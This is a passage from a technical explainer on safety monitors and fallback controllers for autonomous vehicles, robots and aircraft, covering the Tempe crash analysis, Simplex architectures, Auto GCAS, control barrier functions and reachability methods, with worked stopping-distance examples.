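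In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (2022), Bernhard, Hart and colleagues apply this idea to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances in traffic. An engineer chooses an acceptable risk, and the method computes an envelope whose probability of being too small is at most that risk. In simulated motorway merging, they could trade safety against performance by changing the risk level. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a related extension of RSS in which the perception system's confidence gives a lower bound on the probability that an action is safe. If the system assigns 99 percent probability to the true scene being one of several possibilities, an action that is safe in all of them is safe with at least 99 percent probability.

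That confidence has to be accurate, but it can be very wrong, as when the digit network was 95 percent confident about a picture of clothes. The bell curve is also least reliable at its extremes, where the one-in-a-million margin comes from. And a margin can't help with an obstacle the car hasn't detected, because there is no measured gap to add it to.

### The connected dependability cage

A monitor can avoid part of this problem by detecting obstacles without having to identify them. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for a driverless delivery vehicle. It computes a safe zone from the vehicle's speed and steering angle, based on its braking path. If lidar detects any object in the zone, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. A separate input monitor measures the sharpness of the camera images and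 stops the vehicle if they are too blurred.

A remote operator then looks at the sensor data and decides how to continue. In the planned delivery scenario, a narrow stretch of road triggers a stop, and the operator lets the vehicle continue at a lower speed with a smaller safe zone. In another case, leaves cover the camera, and the operator has to ask the postman to remove them.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tried the system on a model car and on a full-size vehicle at a test track. They drove the full-size vehicle towards stationary obstacles at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least a metre away. They also filtered out stray lidar points until it could drive several laps without a needless stop, and tested the camera check by hanging a cloth in front of the lens. These trials show that the parts work together, but the team tuned the system on the same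 kind of run that they report, and they don't give rates of missed or false alarms. The low speeds also made stopping easier. With braking of 5 m/s², a vehicle needs about 3 metres to stop from 20 km/h, compared with 40 metres from 20 m/s (72 km/h).

Earlier designs for the dependability cage included another monitor, which checks whether the current situation resembles those covered in testing, but the delivery project didn't build it.

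### Missed alarms, false alarms and delay

A missed alarm occurs when there is a hazard and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports a hazard that doesn't exist. Detection delay is the time between the start of an error and the alarm. If the obstacle in the running example first comes into view at 60 metres, the car has 20 metres more than it needs to stop, and it travels those 20 metres during a one-second delay.

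Reducing one of these usually makes another worse, and the rarity of real hazards makes the choice harder than it looks. Suppose a monitor checks the road once a second, and a hazard is present in one check out of 10,000. The monitor detects 99 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe checks. In a million checks:

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
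| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor is right 99 percent of the time, yet only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 percent. The car would get a false alarm every 100 seconds or so. (A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 percent of the time, so overall accuracy says very little here.) In general, if hazards occur in a fraction p of checks, the monitor detects a fraction d of them, and it raises a false alarm in a fraction f of safe checks, then

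share of alarms that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

For half the alarms to be real, f must fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. Better training of the controller can lower the share of alarms that are real even further, because it makes hazards rarer.

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors in successive checks were independent, false alarms would fall to one in 10,000, while detection would fall only to 98 percent. About half the alarms would then be real. But the second check takes another second, during which the vehicle travels 20 metres, and the errors are seldom independent, since a shadow that causes an error in one check will probably cause one in the next.

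Another remedy is to ignore errors that don't matter. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes constructing another plausible version of the scene for each failure that a monitor reports, then comparing the risk of the car's planned path in the two versions. A large error in the estimated position of a car on a side street may not affect the plan, while a small error in the lane ahead may call for braking. This method can prevent needless manoeuvres without a fixed waiting period, but it can't detect failures that the monitor missed.

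### The delay in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, close to the 20 m/s in the running example.

| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted the woman | Response |
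|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Hold back braking for one second |
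| 0.2 | Still a bicycle in the car's path | Sound an alert and plan a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It took 4.4 seconds from the first detection to recognise an emergency. Output monitors can check for inconsistencies such as repeated changes of classification.

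The one-second pause, which Uber called "action suppression", was deliberate. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden change in braking. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the human operator could take over, although the system gave no alert. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable, given that other vehicles had hit its self-driving test cars from behind 25 times in the previous year and a half.

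The pause used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained. After it, a second rule allowed the software to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it would only make it less severe. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that this design had reduced safety, particularly because it also ruled out braking to make a crash less severe.

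Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching 7 m/s² would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking under this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph. Without the limit, braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced it to about 17 mph and delayed the car's arrival by nearly half a second, which might have given the pedestrian time to get clear.

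The car came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off in self-driving mode, partly because its radar and the self-driving system's radar could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. However, in a track test with a dummy, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

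After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, let the car brake to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's system on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car needs about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 44 mph, so the software can decide whether to brake when objects are much closer.

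## Fallback controllers and the states they can recover from

An alarm prevents a crash only if something can still act on it. Uber relied mainly on its operator, who was looking down. The Simplex architecture instead switches to a second controller while that controller can still prevent the harm.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller does the ordinary work and may contain neural networks that nobody can verify. Engineers prove that a much simpler fallback controller keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states, called the recoverable region. Switching logic hands control to the fallback controller whenever the machine is about to leave that region. Engineers first used Simplex to upgrade control software safely on running systems.

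### Using simplicity to control complexity

The argument for this design comes from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates it with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is simple but slow, and also have a much faster program that they can't verify. They run the fast program behind a checker that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the program finishes, the checker reads through the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does.

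A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha uses an easier test, which checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command leads to. If it could, the switching logic accepts the command without having to judge whether the network drives well.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Trust in this fallback controller comes largely from long experience, which is weaker evidence than a proof but covers real flying conditions.

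### The safety proof

Let R be the recoverable region. The proof requires two facts:

1. Every state in R meets the safety constraint.
2. From any state in R, the fallback controller's action leads to another state in R, whatever disturbance occurs.

The second fact makes R an invariant set under the fallback controller. At each step, the switching logic predicts where the requested action could lead. If every possible next state is in R, it passes the action on. Otherwise, it applies the fallback controller's action.

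Suppose the machine is in R at step k. If the logic passes the request, the machine is in R at step k + 1 because the logic has checked that it will be. If the logic rejects the request, the machine is in R at step k + 1 by the second fact. By induction, a machine that starts in R stays in R, and by the first fact all those states are safe. This holds for any advanced controller.

In the running example, the fallback controller is full braking, which stops the car from speed v in v²/10 metres. R contains every state in which the gap d is at least v²/10. The car's margin, d − v²/10, is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop.

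In a tenth of a second of full braking, the gap shrinks by 0.1v − 0.025 metres. The stopping distance shrinks by [v² − (v − 0.5)²]/10, which is also 0.1v − 0.025 metres, so the margin stays the same. This proves the second fact. Coasting for the same time leaves the stopping distance unchanged and reduces the margin by 0.1v metres, or 2 metres at 20 m/s. At that speed, the switching logic can allow coasting when the gap is 42 metres but not when it is 41.

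Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, extend this reasoning to traffic. Their induction runs backwards in time. They begin with a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle, which is safe for as long as it stays there. Next they add the states from which the car can reach that one without a collision in a short time, then the states from which it can reach those, and so on. For a car at speed v behind one at speed v_lead, with equal brakes of strength a and a reaction time t, the safe gap is

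v²/2a − v_lead²/2a + vt

With a stopped obstacle and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, this gives 40 + 2 = 42 metres.

They also place imaginary stopped obstacles at the edge of what the sensors can see, so that the car can always stop within the distance it can see. With 60 metres of visibility, the car in the running example could drive at no more than 24 m/s.

A better fallback controller has a larger recoverable region. Pek and Althoff also allow the car to change lanes, which at higher speeds usually takes less distance than stopping. If the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², by their formula it moves 3.5 metres across in 1.2 seconds and travels about 24 metres forward. When the next lane is free, it could therefore wait much longer before reacting than a car that can only brake. The guarantee doesn't cover collisions with a car that cuts in illegally. Pek and Althoff argue that the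 self-driving car would not be accountable for such a collision, but it could still happen.

### Why a limit on the present moment is not enough

The motorway safety cage of Kuutti and colleagues never checks whether the car can still stop. The table shows three cars approaching a stopped obstacle, each with a time to collision of 2 seconds.

| Speed | Gap | Road needed to stop | Braking the cage requires |
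|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | a quarter |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | a quarter |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 90 m | a quarter |

The cage intervenes at a fixed time to collision, which corresponds to a gap proportional to speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At that point, the slowest car therefore has twice the road it needs to stop, while the fastest can no longer stop in time.

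At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle, the car can avoid a collision only by braking fully at once. If it first brakes at a quarter of full force for a tenth of a second, it will be 1.5 metres too close to stop in time, and will hit the obstacle at almost 4 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. The researchers tuned the thresholds for a moving car ahead, but changing them can't fully fix the problem because no single time-to-collision threshold is right for every speed.

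### Switching too late or too early

Even with the correct region, the logic can switch too late. If it checks only the car's current position, it can classify the car as safe at 41 metres and then let it coast to 39, which is outside the region. It has to check the predicted next state or keep an equivalent margin. Delays also shrink the region. If the brakes take half a second to respond, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs another 10 metres to stop. Engineers have to prove that the fallback controller, as built, can recover from every state in the region with its real brakes and delays.

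Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, faced this problem on physical hardware. In their first experiment, a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright at its end. The advanced controller is a neural network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation. The fallback controller is a standard linear formula. Its true recoverable region is unknown, so the researchers estimated it with an ellipsoid: the set of states x for which

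xᵀPx < 1

Here x contains two angles and their rates of change, and P is a 4 × 4 matrix that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible within the region. The left side is an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

They note that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, but they left the prediction out because the computer had little time to spare. The ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, so they expected the fallback controller to recover even after a slightly late switch, and in their tests it always did. They also simulated starting states along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the pendulum's properties by 5 percent, and the controller recovered from every state they tried. These results are good evidence that the switch came early enough, but they don't replace the induction proof.

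If the region is too small, the fallback controller takes over earlier than necessary. This happens because verification tools use approximate bounds and often fail to prove that a recoverable state is recoverable. For example, if the car can stop from 40 metres but a tool can prove only that it can stop from 50, the fallback controller would take over about 10 metres too early. Many designs skip verifying the fallback controller by assuming it has already been done, but Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee is then lost.

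Their own method starts with a small proven region and enlarges it during operation. After a switch, a program examines the states the rejected command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback controller is safe from one of them, it adds to the region that state and the states the controller would pass through from there, so the same command won't cause a switch next time. If the proof fails, the program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known region and adds it to the fallback controller as a patch. Like safe-region learning, this enlarges a set of states known to be safe, but each addition requires a proof instead of an experiment.

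### Switching back

Once the danger has passed, the advanced controller should usually resume, but returning control too early can make the machine alternate between controllers. Suppose the car in the running example is 41.92 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its network always commands coasting. The switching logic brakes fully for two steps. By then the car is slow enough to coast safely for one step, so the logic releases the brakes for a tenth of a second. This uses up almost all the margin, and the car then brakes fully until it has nearly stopped.

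The induction still holds because the car never leaves the recoverable region. But sudden switching is uncomfortable, wears out the machine and can upset a driver behind. It can also cause oscillations if the controllers give conflicting commands.

The usual remedy is to require a larger margin for switching back than for switching away. Nesti and colleagues returned control to the network only when the instability index had fallen below 0.1, which is about a third of the way from balanced to the edge because the index is quadratic. When they pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling, and the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which brought the pole nearly upright before the network resumed control. Designers can instead blend the two controllers' commands smoothly, without switching.

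Requiring a larger margin before the network resumes control works only if the fallback controller increases the margin. Full braking in front of a stopped obstacle keeps the margin constant, so a car that had to regain 10 metres of margin would brake to a standstill. The network could resume only after the obstacle had moved or someone had intervened.

In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, a person made that decision. A small neural network, trained in simulation, drove a four-wheeled rover down a laboratory corridor. The monitor used three zones based on lidar distances. The rover's speed was limited to 1.5 and 1 m/s in the outer two zones. In the innermost zone, the rover stopped, and a human operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

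The researchers tested whether the rover would stop in time by driving it toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar readings. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack. The rover swerved more, and the zones slowed it several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without stopping.

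The side zones were kept small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. This was safe at the network's usual limit of 1 m/s, but only the front zones were tested at full speed. The published results cover individual runs and give no failure rates, so they show that the design works on real hardware but not how reliable it is.

The hardware also addressed two conditions that Sha sets for any such design: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must always run on time. A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept the networks apart from the monitor and the fallback controller. The pendulum's monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the network's commands stopped arriving. The pendulum needed a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of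 10,000 round trips through the network took 3.98 milliseconds.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

A car or rover can usually stop safely, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback controller needs a behaviour that it can continue safely. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross while a human works out what to do. The aircraft can keep circling only until they run low on fuel.

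Proving a fallback controller for such a system can be very hard. Black-Box Simplex doesn't require that proof. The fallback controller can even be faulty, because a checker examines each of its plans before the machine relies on it. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The fallback controller builds a backup plan that begins with that action.
3. The checker predicts the result of the whole plan, including what happens if its last command continues forever.
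4. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the old one stays.
5. The machine carries out the next action in the stored plan.

Suppose the car has 43 metres in which to stop and the network outputs a coast command. The plan "coast for one step, then brake fully" takes 42 metres, so the checker accepts it and the car coasts, which leaves 41 metres. The network outputs another coast command, but the new plan would also take 42 metres, so the checker rejects it. The car continues the stored plan, which is now to brake fully, and stops with a metre to spare.

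The safety proof is another induction. If the stored plan is safe forever, the rest of it is still safe after the car carries out one action, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan. The car must therefore start with a safe plan. After that, a bad fallback controller affects performance but not safety. If it always braked at 4 m/s², the checker would reject further coasting when the gap fell below 52 metres, and the car would stop earlier than it had to. Control returns to the advanced controller as soon as the checker accepts a new plan.

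Mehmood and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, robots started around a circle and had to swap sides without colliding. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With 12 robots, the checker rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just over the minimum allowed of 1.7.

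In the second simulation, F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The fallback controller used neural networks that compress the instructions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered only two aircraft at a time, so larger groups were a severe test.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks used directly | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
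|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The checker required at least 1,500 feet between aircraft. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but made the aircraft turn much further than necessary, while Black-Box Simplex changed their paths less. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

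A separation only six inches above the limit is acceptable if the predictions are exact. But the checker used the same aircraft model as the simulation, so its predictions were never wrong. Real aircraft meet gusts and have imperfect sensors, so the checker has to compute every state that a plan could lead to. The researchers did this for seven robots in about 2 milliseconds, but not for the aircraft. The possible states also spread out over time, because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands and doesn't correct errors.

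Computing speed also limits how far ahead the system can simulate. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the aircraft received new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight between commands, but the aircraft need well over a minute to cross the circle. A real system would need faster code or several processors.

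### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fallback controllers can also supervise people. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers and must stay safe however often they press the button. Fighter aircraft have used a more demanding version, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for over a decade. It takes control from a pilot who is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

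The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the aircraft's projected path for a collision, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that the aircraft rolls until its wings are level at the last instant, then pulls up at 5 g. In one case, an F-16 student pilot fainted during a hard manoeuvre, and the system had begun the recovery when the student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

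The strength of the pull-up largely determines how close to the ground the pilot can fly before the system has to intervene. At 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up loses about 135 metres of height and a 2 g pull-up loses about 510, not counting the height lost during the roll.

Avoiding needless interventions is essential. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists three principles: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. According to the report, pilots often ignore or switch off warning systems that give too many needless alerts. The system should therefore intervene as late as it can while still leaving enough height to recover.

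According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's test programme, completed in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would very likely be below about one in 550. The system entered service in 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says it can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and counting a save requires judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a dive.

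Use of the ground collision avoidance system is still spreading. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel would install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports similar plans for two types of US Navy jet.

This record shows that a fallback controller can act very late and still be dependable. But pilots rarely need rescuing, whereas a learned controller might constantly fly close to the limit and trigger far more recoveries. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS if it makes a mistake, but giving an unverified network the same power would remove the safety guarantee.

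Returning control is harder when the pilot may be unconscious. LeClair and colleagues consider several options for light civil aircraft, including handing control straight back and keeping the autopilot on until the pilot disengages it. They draw on 53 test flights of an experimental system. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights revealed critical deficiencies in its software. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so the system has to act earlier than one on a fighter jet. The tests suggested that having several escape paths to choose from can partly make up for the weaker pull.

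## Safety filters that change an action as little as possible

When Auto GCAS or a Simplex switch intervenes, it replaces the whole command, even if a small correction would do. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle 60 metres away has to start slowing soon, but it doesn't need an emergency stop. A safety filter passes on a requested action if it is safe and otherwise changes it, ideally as little as possible.

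### Allowed states and safe states

An allowed state breaks no rule now, but harm may already be unavoidable, as with the car 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) call the set of allowed states the constraint set and warn that it isn't necessarily a safe set.

Two definitions make the difference exact. A set S is forward invariant under a given controller if every run that starts in S stays in S:

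x(0) in S ⟹ x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0

S is control invariant if at least one controller, within the machine's physical limits, makes it forward invariant. The car's recoverable region, d ≥ v²/10, is control invariant because full braking keeps the car in it, but it isn't forward invariant under a network that lets the car coast into obstacles. The filter has to make the region forward invariant whatever action the network outputs.

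Engineers want the largest control invariant set that contains only allowed states, because a smaller one can rule out useful actions. For example, the states in which the car is standing still form a control invariant set, but a filter that kept the car there would never let it drive. The largest set for the car is d ≥ v²/10, since even full braking can't prevent a collision from any other state. For most machines the largest set is harder to write down, and the main kinds of filter differ in how they find or approximate it.

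### A barrier function for the car

A control barrier function is a number h that is zero or more in every safe state and negative outside, together with a limit on how fast it may fall. For the car, h can be the stopping margin from the previous section:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here a is the strongest braking available. The gap changes at a rate of −v, and the speed changes at a rate of u, the acceleration, so

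dh/dt = −v − vu/a

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. Writing b for the braking, −u, and rearranging gives

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At d = 60 m, v = 20 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the margin h is 60 − 40 = 20 m. The car must brake at 5 × (1 − 0.5 × 20/20) = 2.5 m/s² or harder. The table lists the required braking at other distances for the same speed.

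| Gap | Margin h | Least braking the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | None (the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s²) |
| 80 m | 40 m | None (the car may coast) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

If h never falls faster than αh, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a positive margin stays positive and the system stays safe. A margin of 20 metres is still at least 12 metres after one second and 7 metres after two. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result, which requires that in every safe state, some action within the machine's limits satisfies the inequality. For the car, full braking always does, because it makes dh/dt zero.

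Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to the request:

minimise (u − u_network)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits on u

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very fast. Ames and colleagues cite walking robots and scale-model cars that solved similar problems 200 to 1,000 times a second. With only one action to choose, the program caps it at an upper limit that changes over time. At 60 metres, a command to brake at 3 m/s² passes unchanged, and a command to coast becomes braking at 2.5 m/s². If the network keeps commanding the car to coast, the filter's braking peaks at about 3.9 m/s², then eases off as the car slows to a crawl in front of the obstacle. The filter never needs full braking because it starts early.

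The value of α determines how early the car must start braking. With α = 5, it may coast until it is 44 metres from the obstacle, but then has to brake almost fully within a moment. Some older formulations instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so the margin could never shrink and the car would have to brake fully however far away the obstacle was. Ames and colleagues introduced the looser condition to avoid restricting the machine when it is well inside the safe set.

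### Choosing a function that can be enforced

Using the gap alone, h = d, wouldn't work here because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the action, so braking at this instant can't change whether the inequality holds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states formally that the control input must appear in the first derivative of h. With the v² term in the stopping margin, it does. The caged humanoid robot described earlier could use its clearance alone as h because its mathematical model let the controller set the robot's speed directly.

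A function can pass this test and still require more braking than a car can produce. Ames and colleagues began their cruise-control example with a headway rule, h = d − 1.8v. In simulation the car kept its headway but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking, since nothing in the formula restricted them. In the running example, at 20 m/s and 36 metres from the obstacle, h is zero and the filter requires braking of 20/1.8 = 11 m/s², more than twice what the car can produce.

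They then derived barrier functions that include the limit on braking force. Their lane-keeping function has the same form as the car's stopping margin. It is the distance left to the edge of the lane minus the distance needed to stop drifting towards it. They allow a car 0.9 metres on either side of the centre. If it drifts outwards at 1 m/s and can slow its drift at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 metres to stop drifting, so it must start correcting at full strength by the time it is 0.65 metres off centre.

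### Growing a safe set from a backup manoeuvre

Writing a valid h by hand is often too difficult for a machine with many state variables. The backup set method starts from a small, easily understood backup set and enlarges it by simulation. Gacsi and colleagues require that the backup set contain only allowed states, that the fallback controller respect the actuator limits everywhere, and that it keep the machine in the backup set once the machine is there.

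The software then adds every state from which the fallback controller can bring the machine into the backup set within T seconds without breaking a constraint. Suppose the car's backup set is "standing still without having hit anything", and its fallback controller brakes fully. With T = 2 seconds, the enlarged set only covers speeds up to 10 m/s, since full braking slows the car by 5 m/s each second. Covering 20 m/s requires T = 4 seconds. Increasing T enlarges the safe set but requires a longer simulation, which takes more computing.

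Braking as hard as possible isn't always a safe fallback. If a car's left wheels are on ice and its right wheels are on dry road, maximum braking on each side can spin the car. Braking equally on both sides keeps it straight but leaves some of the dry side's grip unused. Gacsi and colleagues built a filter that limits how fast the car may rotate and slide sideways, and brakes as hard as those limits permit. They tested it on a simulated four-wheel car. They point out that many earlier designers chose the backup set by physical intuition and did not necessarily verify that the fallback controller keeps the system inside it. They provide a proof for their own design, but it assumes that the driver changes the steering angle slowly, which a driver may not do when the car is pulling to one side.

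### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't commit to one fallback manoeuvre. It searches for a new plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the procedure:

1. The learned controller requests an action.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps every predicted state within the constraints and ends in a small terminal set known to be safe. Among such sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the request.
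3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the first action.
4. If it finds none, it plans over a shorter horizon. The unused part of the last successful plan is always one solution.
5. If that plan runs out, the machine has reached the terminal set, and a simple controller keeps it there.

Black-Box Simplex stores plans in much the same way, but it can only accept or reject a proposed action, while this filter can adjust it. Suppose the car is 41 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network's command is to coast. A Simplex switch would brake fully. The predictive filter would brake at about 2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, which is just enough if the car brakes fully from then on. Making the smallest change now therefore commits the car to full braking a moment later. The barrier function spreads its braking over a longer distance, which would probably feel like less interference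 to a passenger.

As with the backup set method, the horizon must be long enough for the plan to reach a safe state. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a plan that stops the car from 20 m/s needs 40 steps.

Since a model's predictions are never exact, the filter plans against stricter limits than the real ones, and makes them stricter the further ahead it predicts. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, the limits shrink by 2 percent for the first predicted step and, by their formula, by about 38 percent for the twentieth. In this example, a learning algorithm has to swing a simulated pendulum upright (180 degrees) without ever passing 185 degrees. The algorithm succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, with no violation, and the filter intervened less as its model improved. Without the filter, the algorithm broke the limit. A pendulum has only two state variables, though, and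 the filter must solve a planning problem at every step. For a machine with complicated physics, that problem may have many local solutions, and a solver can miss a plan that exists.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly, by working backwards from failure. It assigns each state a value V, the smallest safety distance that will occur under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. For the car, the best control is full braking, and the gap is smallest when the car stops. Therefore V = d − v²/10, which is the h used above.

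A computer usually has to find V numerically. It lays a grid over all possible states, gives each point its present safety distance, and repeatedly updates it. In discrete steps, the update is

V_new(x) = min{ V_old(x), max over u, min over w of V_old(f(x, u, w)) }

where u is the action, w the disturbance and f the physics. Each round looks one step further ahead. The points that end up negative form the backward reachable tube, the states from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

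The grid also limits the method to problems with few state variables. With 51 points for each variable, a three-variable problem has 133,000 grid points, a four-variable problem 6.8 million and an eight-variable problem 46 trillion. Storing the eight-variable grid once would take about 180 terabytes. In October 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* put the practical limit at five or six variables and gave computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems.

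Computation times have since fallen sharply, though the ceiling hasn't moved. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable, and 220 milliseconds with 51 points. At these speeds a robot could recompute its safe set while it moves, as conditions change. If rain reduces the car's available braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 metres to 50, and a table computed for a dry road would wrongly treat distances between the two as safe. Recomputing helps only if something measures the loss of grip. Weekly and Bayen haven't yet tried the solver as a safety filter on a robot; their demonstration assigned six simulated drones to wildfires.

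*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that controllers derived from V don't allow V to fall, which is overly cautious in the same way as the rule dh/dt ≥ 0. Engineers therefore usually let the filter act only near the boundary, which makes it behave much like a Simplex switch. They can also replace h with V in the barrier inequality, so that the filter intervenes gradually.

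Schoellig and colleagues compare the costs of the three methods, which fall at different times.

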